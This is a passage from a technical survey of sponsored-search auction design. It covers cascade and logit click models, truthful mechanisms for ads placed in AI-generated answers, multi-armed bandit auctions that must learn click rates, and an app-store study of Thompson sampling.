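VCG charges advertiser 1 the $0.20 per search that advertiser 2 loses, or $2 per click. The price is $2 because each reader who clicks on advertiser 1's ad would otherwise have clicked on advertiser 2's ad half the time, and a click is worth $4 to advertiser 2.

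Aggarwal, Feldman and colleagues (2008), in *Sponsored Search Auctions with Markovian Users*, study a more general cascade in which each ad has its own chance of keeping the reader going, whether or not the reader clicks. An ad's value per look is its click rate times its value per click. The best order divides this by the chance that the reader stops at the ad. In their example, three ads compete:

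| Ad | Value per look | Chance that the reader goes on | Value per look ÷ chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 75% | $4.00 |
| 2 | $2.00 | 20% | $2.50 |
| 3 | $0.85 | 80% | $4.25 |

With two slots, the best choice is ad 1 followed by ad 2, which yields $1 + 0.75 × $2 = $2.50. Ads 3 and 1 have the highest numbers in the last column, but showing ad 3 and then ad 1 yields only $0.85 + 0.8 × $1 = $1.65. Ad 2 drives most readers away, but that doesn't matter in the last slot because no ad follows it. With three slots, ad 3, which got no slot before, takes the first.

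The ratio therefore determines the order of the ads but not which ads to show. Aggarwal and colleagues found a method that chooses the ads in time nearly proportional to the number of ads. Because the method finds the exact optimum, VCG is truthful. They also prove that a higher bid moves an ad up the page and brings it more clicks, as advertisers expect.

Computing speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Using Yahoo data with ten slots, *Ad auctions and cascade model* (Farina and Gatti, 2015) reports finding the optimal allocation among up to 1,000 ads in less than a second, and approximating it in under 20 milliseconds with an average accuracy above 99 percent. An approximation that good would lose little welfare, but it would need its own proof of monotonicity.

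### Ads inside AI-written answers

When an AI system writes an answer and places ads in it, click rates can depend on both the ad-slot pair and the other ads. In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, each passage of the answer offers a slot, and the platform estimates the chance that each ad would be clicked in each slot if it were the only ad in the answer. An advertiser can have at most one slot, and the platform can limit the total number of ads.

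The paper combines these click rates with two models of how ads compete for a reader, the cascade and the multinomial logit. In the multinomial logit model, a standard tool in economics and marketing, the reader considers all the ads together and chooses one or none.

#### An exact auction for the logit model

In the logit model, each ad has odds *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is its click rate when shown alone. Its chance of a click among other ads is

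its odds ÷ (1 + the sum of all the ads' odds).

Click rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 give odds of 1, 0.67 and 1.5, which add up to 3.17. The three ads therefore get clicks from 24, 16 and 36 percent of readers, whatever order they are shown in.

Adding an ad can lower welfare even if a slot is free. Suppose an answer about a trip to Rome has a passage on flights and one on hotels. A click is worth $10 to a hotel and $4 to an airline, and each ad has a click rate of 0.5 when shown alone in its own passage. The hotel's ad alone yields 0.5 × $10 = $5 per reader. If both ads are shown, a third of readers click each one, which yields ($10 + $4) ÷ 3 = $4.67. An extra ad raises welfare only if its value per click is greater than the welfare without it, so the airline would need to value a click at more than $5 to get a place.

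The best set of ads is hard to find by inspection because total welfare is a fraction, and every ad adds to both the numerator and the denominator. The paper turns the problem into a linear program by dividing every decision variable by the denominator, which makes the objective an ordinary sum. The linear program could assign an ad half to one slot and half to another, but the welfare of any such assignment is a weighted average of the welfare of whole matchings, so some whole matching is at least as good.

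The platform can therefore find the exact optimum quickly, and VCG makes honest bidding each advertiser's best strategy. In the Rome example, the hotel pays $2 per reader, or $4 a click, for keeping the airline out. The platform can also maximize revenue by replacing values with virtual values. This version is only approximately truthful, because its payments depend on areas under curves, and the curves may have too many steps to compute those areas exactly.

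### A good approximation or a monotone one

If readers follow the cascade, their reading order also matters. In this model the platform chooses the order of the passages, so for any given matching it should put the ads in order of value. Choosing the matching is difficult because nobody knows a fast exact method when click rates can differ for every pair of ad and slot.

*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* offers two approximate methods. The more accurate one replaces welfare with a simpler quantity. To compute it, the method goes through the ads from highest value to lowest, counting each at its full click rate and ignoring the readers lost to earlier ads, until the click rates add up to 1. It reduces the last ad's click rate so that the total is exactly 1, and leaves out any later ads.

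The simplified total is at least the true welfare and at most four times as much. The upper bound follows from two facts about the ads up to the point where the counted click rates pass one half. At least half of the readers reach each of these ads, so the simplified total at most doubles their contribution. These ads also make up at least half of the simplified total, because they cover at least half of the counted clicks and have the highest values, and this gives the second factor of 2. A fast algorithm can come as close as desired to the best simplified total, so the method guarantees nearly a quarter of the best possible welfare.

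But nobody has proved that this method is monotone, and so nobody knows whether any payments make it truthful. Jiang, Gao and Cai (2026), in *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, show that the simplified total itself is a cause for concern. In their example, advertisers 1 and 2 bid $2 and $1, and advertiser 3 raises its bid from 40 to 60 cents. The two matchings that matter are these:

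| | Matching A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rates of ads 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.6 |
| Simplified total when advertiser 3 bids $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.79 |
| Simplified total when advertiser 3 bids $0.60 | $0.90 | $0.91 |
| Clicks that ad 3 actually gets, per reader | 0.486 | 0.3825 |

The simplified total counts 0.5 clicks for ad 3 in matching A and 0.6 in matching B, so a higher bid from ad 3 favors B, even though ad 3 actually gets fewer clicks there. Even an algorithm that maximizes the simplified total exactly is therefore not monotone. The approximate algorithm might still be monotone, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

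The other method is monotone. It sorts the pairs of ad and slot into buckets by click rate, with one bucket for rates above ½, another for rates from ¼ to ½, and so on. It then picks a bucket at random and fills slots only from that bucket, starting with the pair that has the highest bid times click rate. Pairs in a bucket have similar click rates, so one can prove that a higher bid never reduces an ad's clicks. But the method may pick a bucket that doesn't contain the best ads. With *m* slots there are about log₂(4*m*) buckets, which is four for four slots and six for 16, and the guaranteed share of the best welfare is inversely proportional to the number of buckets.

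The paper left open whether a fast method could be monotone and still guarantee a constant fraction of the best welfare.

### Dropping ads at random

Two groups independently answered yes in October 2026. Both choose a set of ads and then leave some out at random. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this "click thinning" in *Truthful by Omission*. An early ad takes readers from every ad after it, so the platform shows early ads less often. With the right probabilities, each ad's chance of a click follows a simple formula, which lets the platform find the exact best choice.

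#### The three-ad example

In Jiang and colleagues' version, the platform chooses which ads go in which slots and designates one ad to come last. It always shows that ad. It keeps each earlier ad with probability

1 ÷ (1 + the click rates of this ad and of any that follow it, leaving out the last ad).

Suppose the click rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 and the third ad is the last one.

1. The platform keeps the first ad with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 52.6 percent. The ad then gets a click from 0.526 × 0.5 = 26.3 percent of readers, and 73.7 percent read on.
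2. It keeps the second ad with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 71.4 percent. The ad gets a click from 0.737 × 0.714 × 0.4 = 21.1 percent of readers, and 52.6 percent read on.
3. It always keeps the third ad, which gets a click from 0.526 × 0.6 = 31.6 percent of readers.

Every ad gets 10/19, or 52.6 percent, of the clicks it would get alone. In general, this common fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of the click rates of all the ads except the last). The platform can make this fraction largest by putting the ad with the highest click rate last.

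Liu and colleagues assume that the order of the passages is fixed before the auction, so they can't choose which ad comes last. Their improved version uses odds in place of click rates to set the probabilities, and it keeps the three ads with probabilities of 48, 52.6 and 100 percent. The resulting clicks are exactly those of the logit model, although the readers still follow the cascade:

| Share of readers who click | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Any ad |
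|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show all three ads | 50% | 20% | 18% | 88% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 26.3% | 21.1% | 31.6% | 78.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 24% | 16% | 36% | 76% |

Random omission thus turns a problem with no known fast solution into one that linear programming can solve, at the cost of some clicks.

#### Choosing the ads and the prices

In Jiang and colleagues' version, expected welfare is the common fraction multiplied by the sum of each chosen ad's value times its click rate. This product is again a ratio of two sums. The platform solves a linear program for each ad-slot pair that could come last and takes the best result.

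If each of the three advertisers values a click at $10, the platform chooses all three ads, for expected welfare of $7.89 per reader, compared with a best possible $8.80. If they value a click at $10, $4 and $2, the best possible welfare is $6.16, from showing all three ads without omissions. With omissions, three ads would yield only $4.11, so the platform shows the first ad alone for $5, about 19 percent below the best.

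Click rates alone determine the probabilities of keeping each ad, so the menu of lotteries is fixed before anyone bids. The platform picks the exact best lottery on the menu, and by the argument from the two inequalities, a higher bid never brings fewer expected clicks. VCG payments over the same menu then make honest bidding optimal in expectation. In the last example, the best lottery without advertiser 1 shows the other two ads and yields $2 per reader, so advertiser 1 pays $2 per reader, or $4 a click.

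Both groups can collect the payment as a price per click that never exceeds the advertiser's bid, so an honest advertiser can't lose money on any click, whatever the random draw.

#### Why the loss is at most half

Jiang and colleagues prove the guarantee by comparing the best possible display with lotteries that keep every ad at random. If a lottery drops the last ad at random too, as in Liu and colleagues' basic version, its welfare is

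(the sum of value × click rate) ÷ (1 + the sum of the click rates).

Let *r* be the most that any such lottery yields. Then, for every set of ads, the sum of value times click rate is at most *r* × (1 + the sum of the click rates).

Cutting off the best display where the reader stops leaves a piece containing exactly the ads the reader reaches, including any ad that gets the click. On average, the sum of value times click rate over this piece therefore equals the true welfare of the display, and the sum of the click rates equals the chance that the reader clicks on anything. In the three-ad example, the piece has one ad half the time, two ads 20 percent of the time and three ads 30 percent of the time. The sum of the click rates averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.88, the same as the 88 percent chance of a click. This chance can't exceed 1, so the best welfare is at most *r* ×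 (1 + 1) = 2*r*. Always keeping the last ad can only improve on *r*, so the mechanism achieves at least half of the best welfare.

The guarantee is much better when there are few ads and click rates are low. Liu and colleagues prove that their improved mechanism is within a factor of 2 − (1 − *δ*)^(*K* − 1) of the best welfare, where *K* is the maximum number of ads and *δ* the highest click rate. With four ads and click rates up to 10 percent, the factor is 1.27, so the mechanism achieves at least about 79 percent of the best welfare.

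No rule that must keep the passages in a fixed order can guarantee more, even if it knows the advertisers' values and has unlimited computing time. Suppose three ads with click rates of 10 percent and clicks worth $1 come before an ad with a click rate of 1 percent and clicks worth $100. The last ad alone yields $1 per reader. Showing any of the others as well doesn't help, because each click on them yields $1 but removes a reader who is worth $1 on average to the last ad. With the valuable ad first, the four ads together would yield $1.27. In the worst case, truthfulness therefore causes no loss of value beyond the loss from the fixed order.

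In Jiang and colleagues' model, the platform can choose the order of the ads, and the factor of 2 is the limit only for their menu. It isn't known whether another fast monotone method could do better. Choosing the last ad at random might help. If two ads with click rates of 0.5 appear in random order, each gets a click from 37.5 percent of readers, compared with 33.3 percent when the platform fixes the last ad in advance. Nobody knows whether a platform could optimize quickly over such lotteries.

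Simulations suggest that typical losses are much smaller than half. In 12,000 small random auctions, Jiang and colleagues' mechanism averaged between 85 and 93 percent of the best welfare, depending on the setting, while the bucket method averaged between 35 and 49 percent. Choosing the best simplified total averaged at least 95 percent, so giving up monotonicity would still increase welfare. Liu and colleagues' mechanism averaged between 89 and 96 percent when it could show more than one ad. They also found that part of the bucket method's loss is avoidable. When all click rates were at most 10 percent and there were four slots, every pair was in the same bucket, so three draws out of four produced no ads. Skipping the empty buckets raised the method's average from 25 to 99 percent, compared with 93 percent for their own mechanism.

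#### What the guarantees depend on

All of these simulations use invented click rates and readers who follow the cascade exactly. Jeziorski and Segal's evidence that ads lower on the page also matter is a problem for the theory as well, because the probabilities of dropping an ad are correct only if an ad can't affect the ones above it. The theory further assumes that leaving out an ad doesn't change the rest of the answer or the click rates of other ads among the readers who reach them. This is plausible if each ad is a separate insertion, and less so if the AI system mentions sponsors in its own sentences. Liu and colleagues point out that a platform could test this by checking whether those click rates change when other ads are left out, since omitting ads at random amounts to an experiment.

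The mechanisms are truthful only in expectation. In the three-ad example, the first ad wins a slot but is not shown 47 percent of the time, which an advertiser may find hard to accept. Jiang and colleagues' version also requires the platform to control the reading order without affecting click rates. Neither group designed its mechanism to maximize revenue.

Truthfulness also requires accurate click rates. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the platform uses click rates of 0.5 for two ads whose true rates are 0.8. Advertiser A bids $1, and a click is worth $1.50 to advertiser B, whose ad comes after A's. If B bids honestly, the platform selects both ads, and B gets a click from 37.3 percent of readers at 50 cents each, for a profit of 37.3 cents per reader. If B bids $3, the platform shows only B's ad, and B gets a click from 80 percent of readers at $1 each, which raises its profit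 to 40 cents per reader.

If no estimated click rate is off by more than *ε*, no value exceeds *V* and the platform shows at most *K* ads, an advertiser can gain at most 2 × *V* × *K* × *ε* by lying, so small errors create little incentive to do so. Jiang and colleagues tested larger errors, with estimates typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Their mechanism then averaged 78 percent of the best possible welfare, down from 87–89 percent, and got 26 percent in the worst case.

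## Auctions that must learn the click rates

A search engine estimates an ad's click rate from how often users have clicked on it, so it has no good estimate for a new ad until it has shown the ad many times. Each showing loses value if a better ad could have had the slot. The bids also influence which ads the engine learns about, which makes it much harder to set prices that encourage truthful bidding.

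Most of the theory concerns a single slot. In the model from *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008), each advertiser has a private value per click, and each ad has a fixed click rate that nobody knows at first. Each advertiser submits one bid at the start. The search engine then runs *T* rounds, one per search. In each round it shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks. It bills the advertisers after the last round.

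If advertisers were sure to bid honestly, this would be the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each only by playing it. By always playing the machine that looks best so far, the gambler may miss a better one that had an unlucky start.

Suppose a click is worth $10 to advertiser 1 and $4 to advertiser 2, and the true click rates are 4 percent and 12 percent. Showing ad 1 is then worth 40 cents a search, and showing ad 2 is worth 48 cents. If the search engine tries ad 2 ten times, there is a 28 percent chance that nobody clicks. If it then gives up on ad 2, it loses 8 cents on every later search, or about $80,000 over a million searches.

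This loss, called regret, is the welfare from always showing the best ad minus the welfare the auction achieves on average. Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, measure lost revenue instead. They compare the auction with a second-price auction run with known click rates. The second-price auction would charge $3.33 a click to advertiser 2 and earn $400,000 over the million searches.

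### Prices that depend on clicks nobody saw

The truthful payment depends on how many clicks an advertiser would have received with each lower bid. The search engine can calculate this if it knows the click rates. But while it is still learning them, a lower bid would have put other ads on the page, and the clicks on those ads could have changed its later choices.

A two-round example shows the problem. Suppose ad 1 is old and ad 2 is new, and the search engine starts with the same estimated click rate for both. In each round, it shows the ad whose bid times estimated click rate is higher. If it shows ad 2 in round 1, it doubles ad 2's estimate after a click and halves it otherwise. Advertiser 1 bids $10, advertiser 2 bids $4, and advertiser 1 wins both rounds.

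Advertiser 1 needed a bid of $4 to win round 1. The bid it needed to win round 2 depends on what the user in round 1 would have done with ad 2:

- If the user would have ignored ad 2, a bid just above $2 would have won round 2, because ad 2's estimate would have halved.
- If the user would have clicked on ad 2, only a bid above $4 would have won round 2.

A click in round 2 should therefore cost $2 or $4, but the search engine can't know which because it showed ad 1 in round 1.

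The search engine can't make the auction truthful by always charging the same one of the two prices for round 2. Suppose users click on ad 1 whenever they see it, and the search engine always charges the winner of both rounds $4 a click. If a click is worth $5 to advertiser 1 and the first user would have ignored ad 2, an honest bid earns $2. A bid of $3 loses round 1 but wins round 2 at $2, which earns $3. Now suppose the search engine charges $2 for round 2 instead, and a click is worth $3.50 to advertiser 1. A bid of $4.50 wins both rounds and pays $6 for clicks worth $7, so the advertiser gains $1 by overbidding if an honest bid would have won nothing.

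The search engine can avoid the problem by showing ad 2 in round 1 whatever the bids are. It then sees the click it needs. Babaioff and colleagues prove that with two advertisers, every deterministic truthful auction must work like this. If a click in some round can affect a later round, the choice of ad in the earlier round can't depend on the bids. The theorem applies when honesty must be best for every possible sequence of clicks and when multiplying all bids by the same number changes nothing. (It also needs a mild technical condition.)

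The search engine therefore has to learn click rates and earn revenue in separate rounds. Advertisers pay nothing for clicks in the learning rounds, because they would get those clicks with any bid. The search engine also can't use what it sees in the earning rounds to improve its later choices.

### What the separation costs

The simplest auction of this kind has two phases. The search engine first shows each ad a fixed number of times for free. It then gives all the remaining rounds to the ad whose bid times first-phase clicks is highest, and charges the lowest bid that would have won. Honest bidding is optimal because the second phase is a second-price auction with weights that don't depend on the bids.

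For two advertisers and a million rounds, the formula of Babaioff and colleagues gives each ad about 15,000 free showings. In the example, ad 1 would get about 600 clicks and ad 2 about 1,800. Their scores would be 600 × $10 = $6,000 and 1,800 × $4 = $7,200, so advertiser 2 wins and pays $6,000 ÷ 1,800 = $3.33 a click. Welfare falls by 15,000 × 8 cents = $1,200, because each showing of ad 1 is worth 8 cents less than a showing of ad 2. Revenue falls by about $12,000, or 3 percent, because the search engine gives away 30,000 searches that would have earned 40 cents each.

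This is an easy case, because ad 2 is 20 percent better than ad 1. The search engine has to fix the length of the learning phase before it knows how close the ads are. If it shows each ad *N* times, the free phase can cost an amount proportional to *N*. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√*N*, so it may choose an ad that is worse by that much in all the remaining rounds. The total loss is roughly

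*N* + *T* ÷ √*N*,

and the two parts are equal when *N* is *T*^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds.

No separated auction can improve on this rate. If it has many fewer learning rounds, it can't reliably distinguish a click rate of 50 percent from one of 51 percent, and it loses heavily when that difference matters. If it has many more, it loses when the click rates are equal but one advertiser bids half as much as the other, because the learning rounds have to ignore the bids. Choosing at random among separated rules doesn't improve the rate.

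An ordinary bandit algorithm does better because it keeps learning while it earns and stops showing an ad once that ad is clearly worse. Suppose the values of two ads differ by *d* per search. Telling them apart takes about 1/*d*² showings of the worse ad, each of which loses *d*, for a total loss of about 1/*d*. The loss over *T* searches also can't exceed *d* × *T*. The worst case is *d* = 1/√*T*, where both limits equal √*T*.

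The table measures losses in rounds, counting each lost round as the most that one search could be worth. It ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Bandit algorithm with honest bids, √*T* | Truthful deterministic auction, *T*^(2/3) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | 100 (10%) | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (1%) | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,623 (0.003%) | 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 32 |

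Devanur and Kakade call the ratio, *T*^(1/6), the "price of truthfulness". They prove the same lower bound for revenue, even for auctions that may be untruthful for a small share of click sequences.

The loss per search shrinks toward zero under either approach, so it is modest for a popular keyword but matters more for a rare one. A keyword with ten searches a day gets 3,650 a year, and the corresponding losses are 6.5 percent and 1.7 percent. Keywords with fewer than ten searches a day brought in 19 percent of revenue in Yahoo's reserve price experiment.

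The gap is wider when one ad is better by a fixed margin. A good bandit algorithm's loss then grows only with the logarithm of *T*. Going from a million rounds to a billion raises that loss by half, but it makes the two-phase auction's learning phase more than 100 times as long.

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) presents a truthful auction without randomness whose loss also grows logarithmically. This is consistent with the lower bound only if the search engine gives up some protection in the worst case, where the ads are almost tied. A search engine that ignores differences between ads below a fixed size needs only a short learning phase.

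With three or more advertisers, the lower bound also assumes that changing one advertiser's bid never moves a round from one rival to another. Babaioff and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds without this assumption.

### Random bids and rebates

The search engine can recover the better rate if honest bidding has to be best only on average over the engine's own random draws. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) shows how to turn any monotone rule into such an auction while running the rule only once. Before the auction, the search engine secretly lowers each bid with a small probability. Each advertiser then pays its original bid for every click. If the search engine lowered its bid, the advertiser also gets a rebate equal to that payment divided by the probability.

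Suppose one slot gets 200 clicks, advertiser 1 bids $10 and its only rival bids $4, so the ordinary truthful payment is $800. The search engine lowers advertiser 1's bid one time in ten, to a random amount between zero and $10. (It may then lower the bid again, with the same probability each time. The rival's bid stays at $4 to keep the example simple.)

| Advertiser 1's bid | Probability | Clicks | Payment |
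|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $10 | 90% | 200 | $2,000 |
| Falls but stays above $4 | 5.6% | 200 | −$18,000 |
| Falls below $4 | 4.4% | 0 | $0 |

The average payment is about $790. The rebates produce the truthful payment on average because that payment is the full bid for every click minus the area under the curve of clicks against bids. A randomly lowered bid samples one point on that curve, and dividing by the probability of lowering the bid makes the average rebate equal the area. The search engine doesn't have to guess how many clicks a lower bid would have received, because it sometimes runs the auction with one and counts them.

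Babaioff and colleagues combine this with a new bandit algorithm in which raising a bid never loses an advertiser clicks, whatever users do. Its regret is about √*T*, as good as if the bids were honest. Deterministic auctions are therefore held back by missing information about clicks, not by monotonicity. The standard bandit algorithm UCB1 also works, but honest bidding is then best only on average over the clicks as well as the auction's own randomness.

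The drawback is that payments vary widely. In the example, an honest advertiser makes no profit 94 percent of the time and $20,000 the rest of the time. It never loses money, but few marketing departments would accept such bills. Lowering bids less often brings the outcome closer to the original rule but makes the rebates larger. To keep the loss from lowered bids near √*T* over a million rounds, the search engine could lower a bid only about one time in a thousand. The rebate could then leave it paying an advertiser 999 times what the advertiser bid for its clicks. Babaioff and colleagues report a proof by Wilkens and Sivan that no method with a single run has a better worst-case trade-off.

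The improved rate applies to welfare. In *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities*, Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues (2014) expect it to hold for revenue too, but know of no proof.

### Several slots

With several slots, the engine gets click data on several ads from each search, but the clicks depend on the slots as well as the ads. If click rates are separable and the engine knows the slot weights, it can correct for this by dividing each ad's clicks by its slot's weight. Fifty clicks in a slot with half the first slot's weight then count as much as 100 in the first. Devanur and Kakade note that the *T*^(2/3) rate for revenue carries over to several slots under these conditions.

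Unknown weights are a bigger problem than unknown ad qualities. In the running example, the slots get 200 and 100 clicks, and the advertisers bid $10, $4 and $2. When a user clicks on advertiser 1's ad in the first slot, the right price is $2 if the user would also have clicked on it in the second slot, and $4 if not. If the search engine knows the weights, it knows that half of the clicks are of each kind, so it can charge $3 for every click. Without the weights, it would need to see how the same user responds to the same ad in a different slot, which is impossible.

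Gatti and colleagues work out the loss for each case with separable click rates:

| What the search engine must learn | Honesty best for every sequence of clicks | Honesty best on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ad qualities | *T*^(2/3) | No better rate known |
| Slot weights | Proportional to *T* | Zero or a constant |
| Both | Proportional to *T* | *T*^(2/3) |

A loss proportional to *T* means the auction keeps losing the same share of value however long it runs. The loss in the second row can be zero because a search engine that knows the ad qualities can sort the ads without knowing the weights. It needs the weights only for the payments, and it can collect the right amounts on average by charging for clicks in one slot and giving credit for clicks in the next, as Varian and Harris describe.

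Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2010) find in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* that the loss is also proportional to *T* if every ad can have an unrelated click rate in every slot and honesty must be best for every sequence of clicks. Gatti and colleagues find that if readers follow the cascade model, the *T*^(2/3) rate still holds when the engine already knows how likely readers are to continue past each ad, but not when it has to learn this.

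A search engine can estimate slot weights from other keywords, where the bids in this auction have no effect, so assuming known weights is reasonable if all ads share them. Goldman and Rao's experiments suggest that ads don't share them. A search engine would then have to learn how quickly each ad's clicks fall as it moves down the page, and the guarantees are weakest for that problem.

### Learning in an app store

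Real platforms often learn click rates and earn revenue in the same auctions. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) studies a leading Android app store in a large Asian country that sells one sponsored slot above its search results. Advertisers bid per install, and the store ranks them by bid times estimated install rate in a second-price auction.

The store uses Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that starts with a probability distribution over each new ad's install rate and updates it after every showing. In each auction it draws a random rate from the current distribution, so an ad with an uncertain rate sometimes scores high enough to be shown, which lets the store learn more about its rate. The starting distribution has an average of 10 percent. After 10,000 showings and 200 installs, the average falls to 2 percent, which is the observed rate.

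This auction isn't strictly truthful, because a bid affects what the store learns and therefore future prices. An established advertiser could bid low for a while, let a newcomer win and fail, and then return to face a weaker rival. Rashid and colleagues find little sign of this. When newcomers raised the prices that established advertisers paid, those advertisers did not lower their bids. A model that allows for planning ahead fit 93.6 percent of established advertisers best when it gave the future no weight.

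They therefore treat bids as true values and simulate the auction with different starting beliefs. The simulations cover 5.18 million searches on 1,800 non-brand keywords over one week. The data include the bids and scores of losing advertisers, which such datasets usually lack. The install rates come from six months of records.

| Average starting belief | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Highest welfare |
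| 10% | Highest revenue, about 32% more than at 0.2%, with about 5% less welfare |

The typical newcomer's true install rate was only 0.13 percent, so a little optimism about new ads helps welfare. Much more optimism helps revenue, because an overrated newcomer often comes second and sets the winner's price. Suppose the winner bids $10 and has an install rate of 2 percent, for a score of 0.20, and the next score is 0.05. The winner pays $2.50 per install. If a newcomer then bids $1.50 and the store assumes an install rate of 10 percent for it, the newcomer's score is 0.15 and the winner pays $7.50. This raises the price much as inventing a rival's bid would, but the store doesn't break its own rules.

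The gain is largest where the top advertiser is far ahead of the others. Choosing a separate starting belief for each such keyword could almost triple revenue while reducing welfare by less than 1 percent. Another bandit algorithm, which adds a bonus to the score of any ad with few showings, raised about 25 percent more revenue than the best version of Thompson sampling, because losing ads kept their inflated scores for longer and so kept prices high.

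The store already used the 10 percent belief, the highest in the main simulations, so the 32 percent is roughly the extra revenue it earned by using that belief instead of the one that was best for welfare. Rashid and colleagues also simulated established advertisers that plan far ahead, and revenue at the highest belief they tested was only about 9 percent lower. But the store's advertisers managed their budgets by hand, and the simulations included no bidding software, which might be quicker to exploit the way a platform learns.
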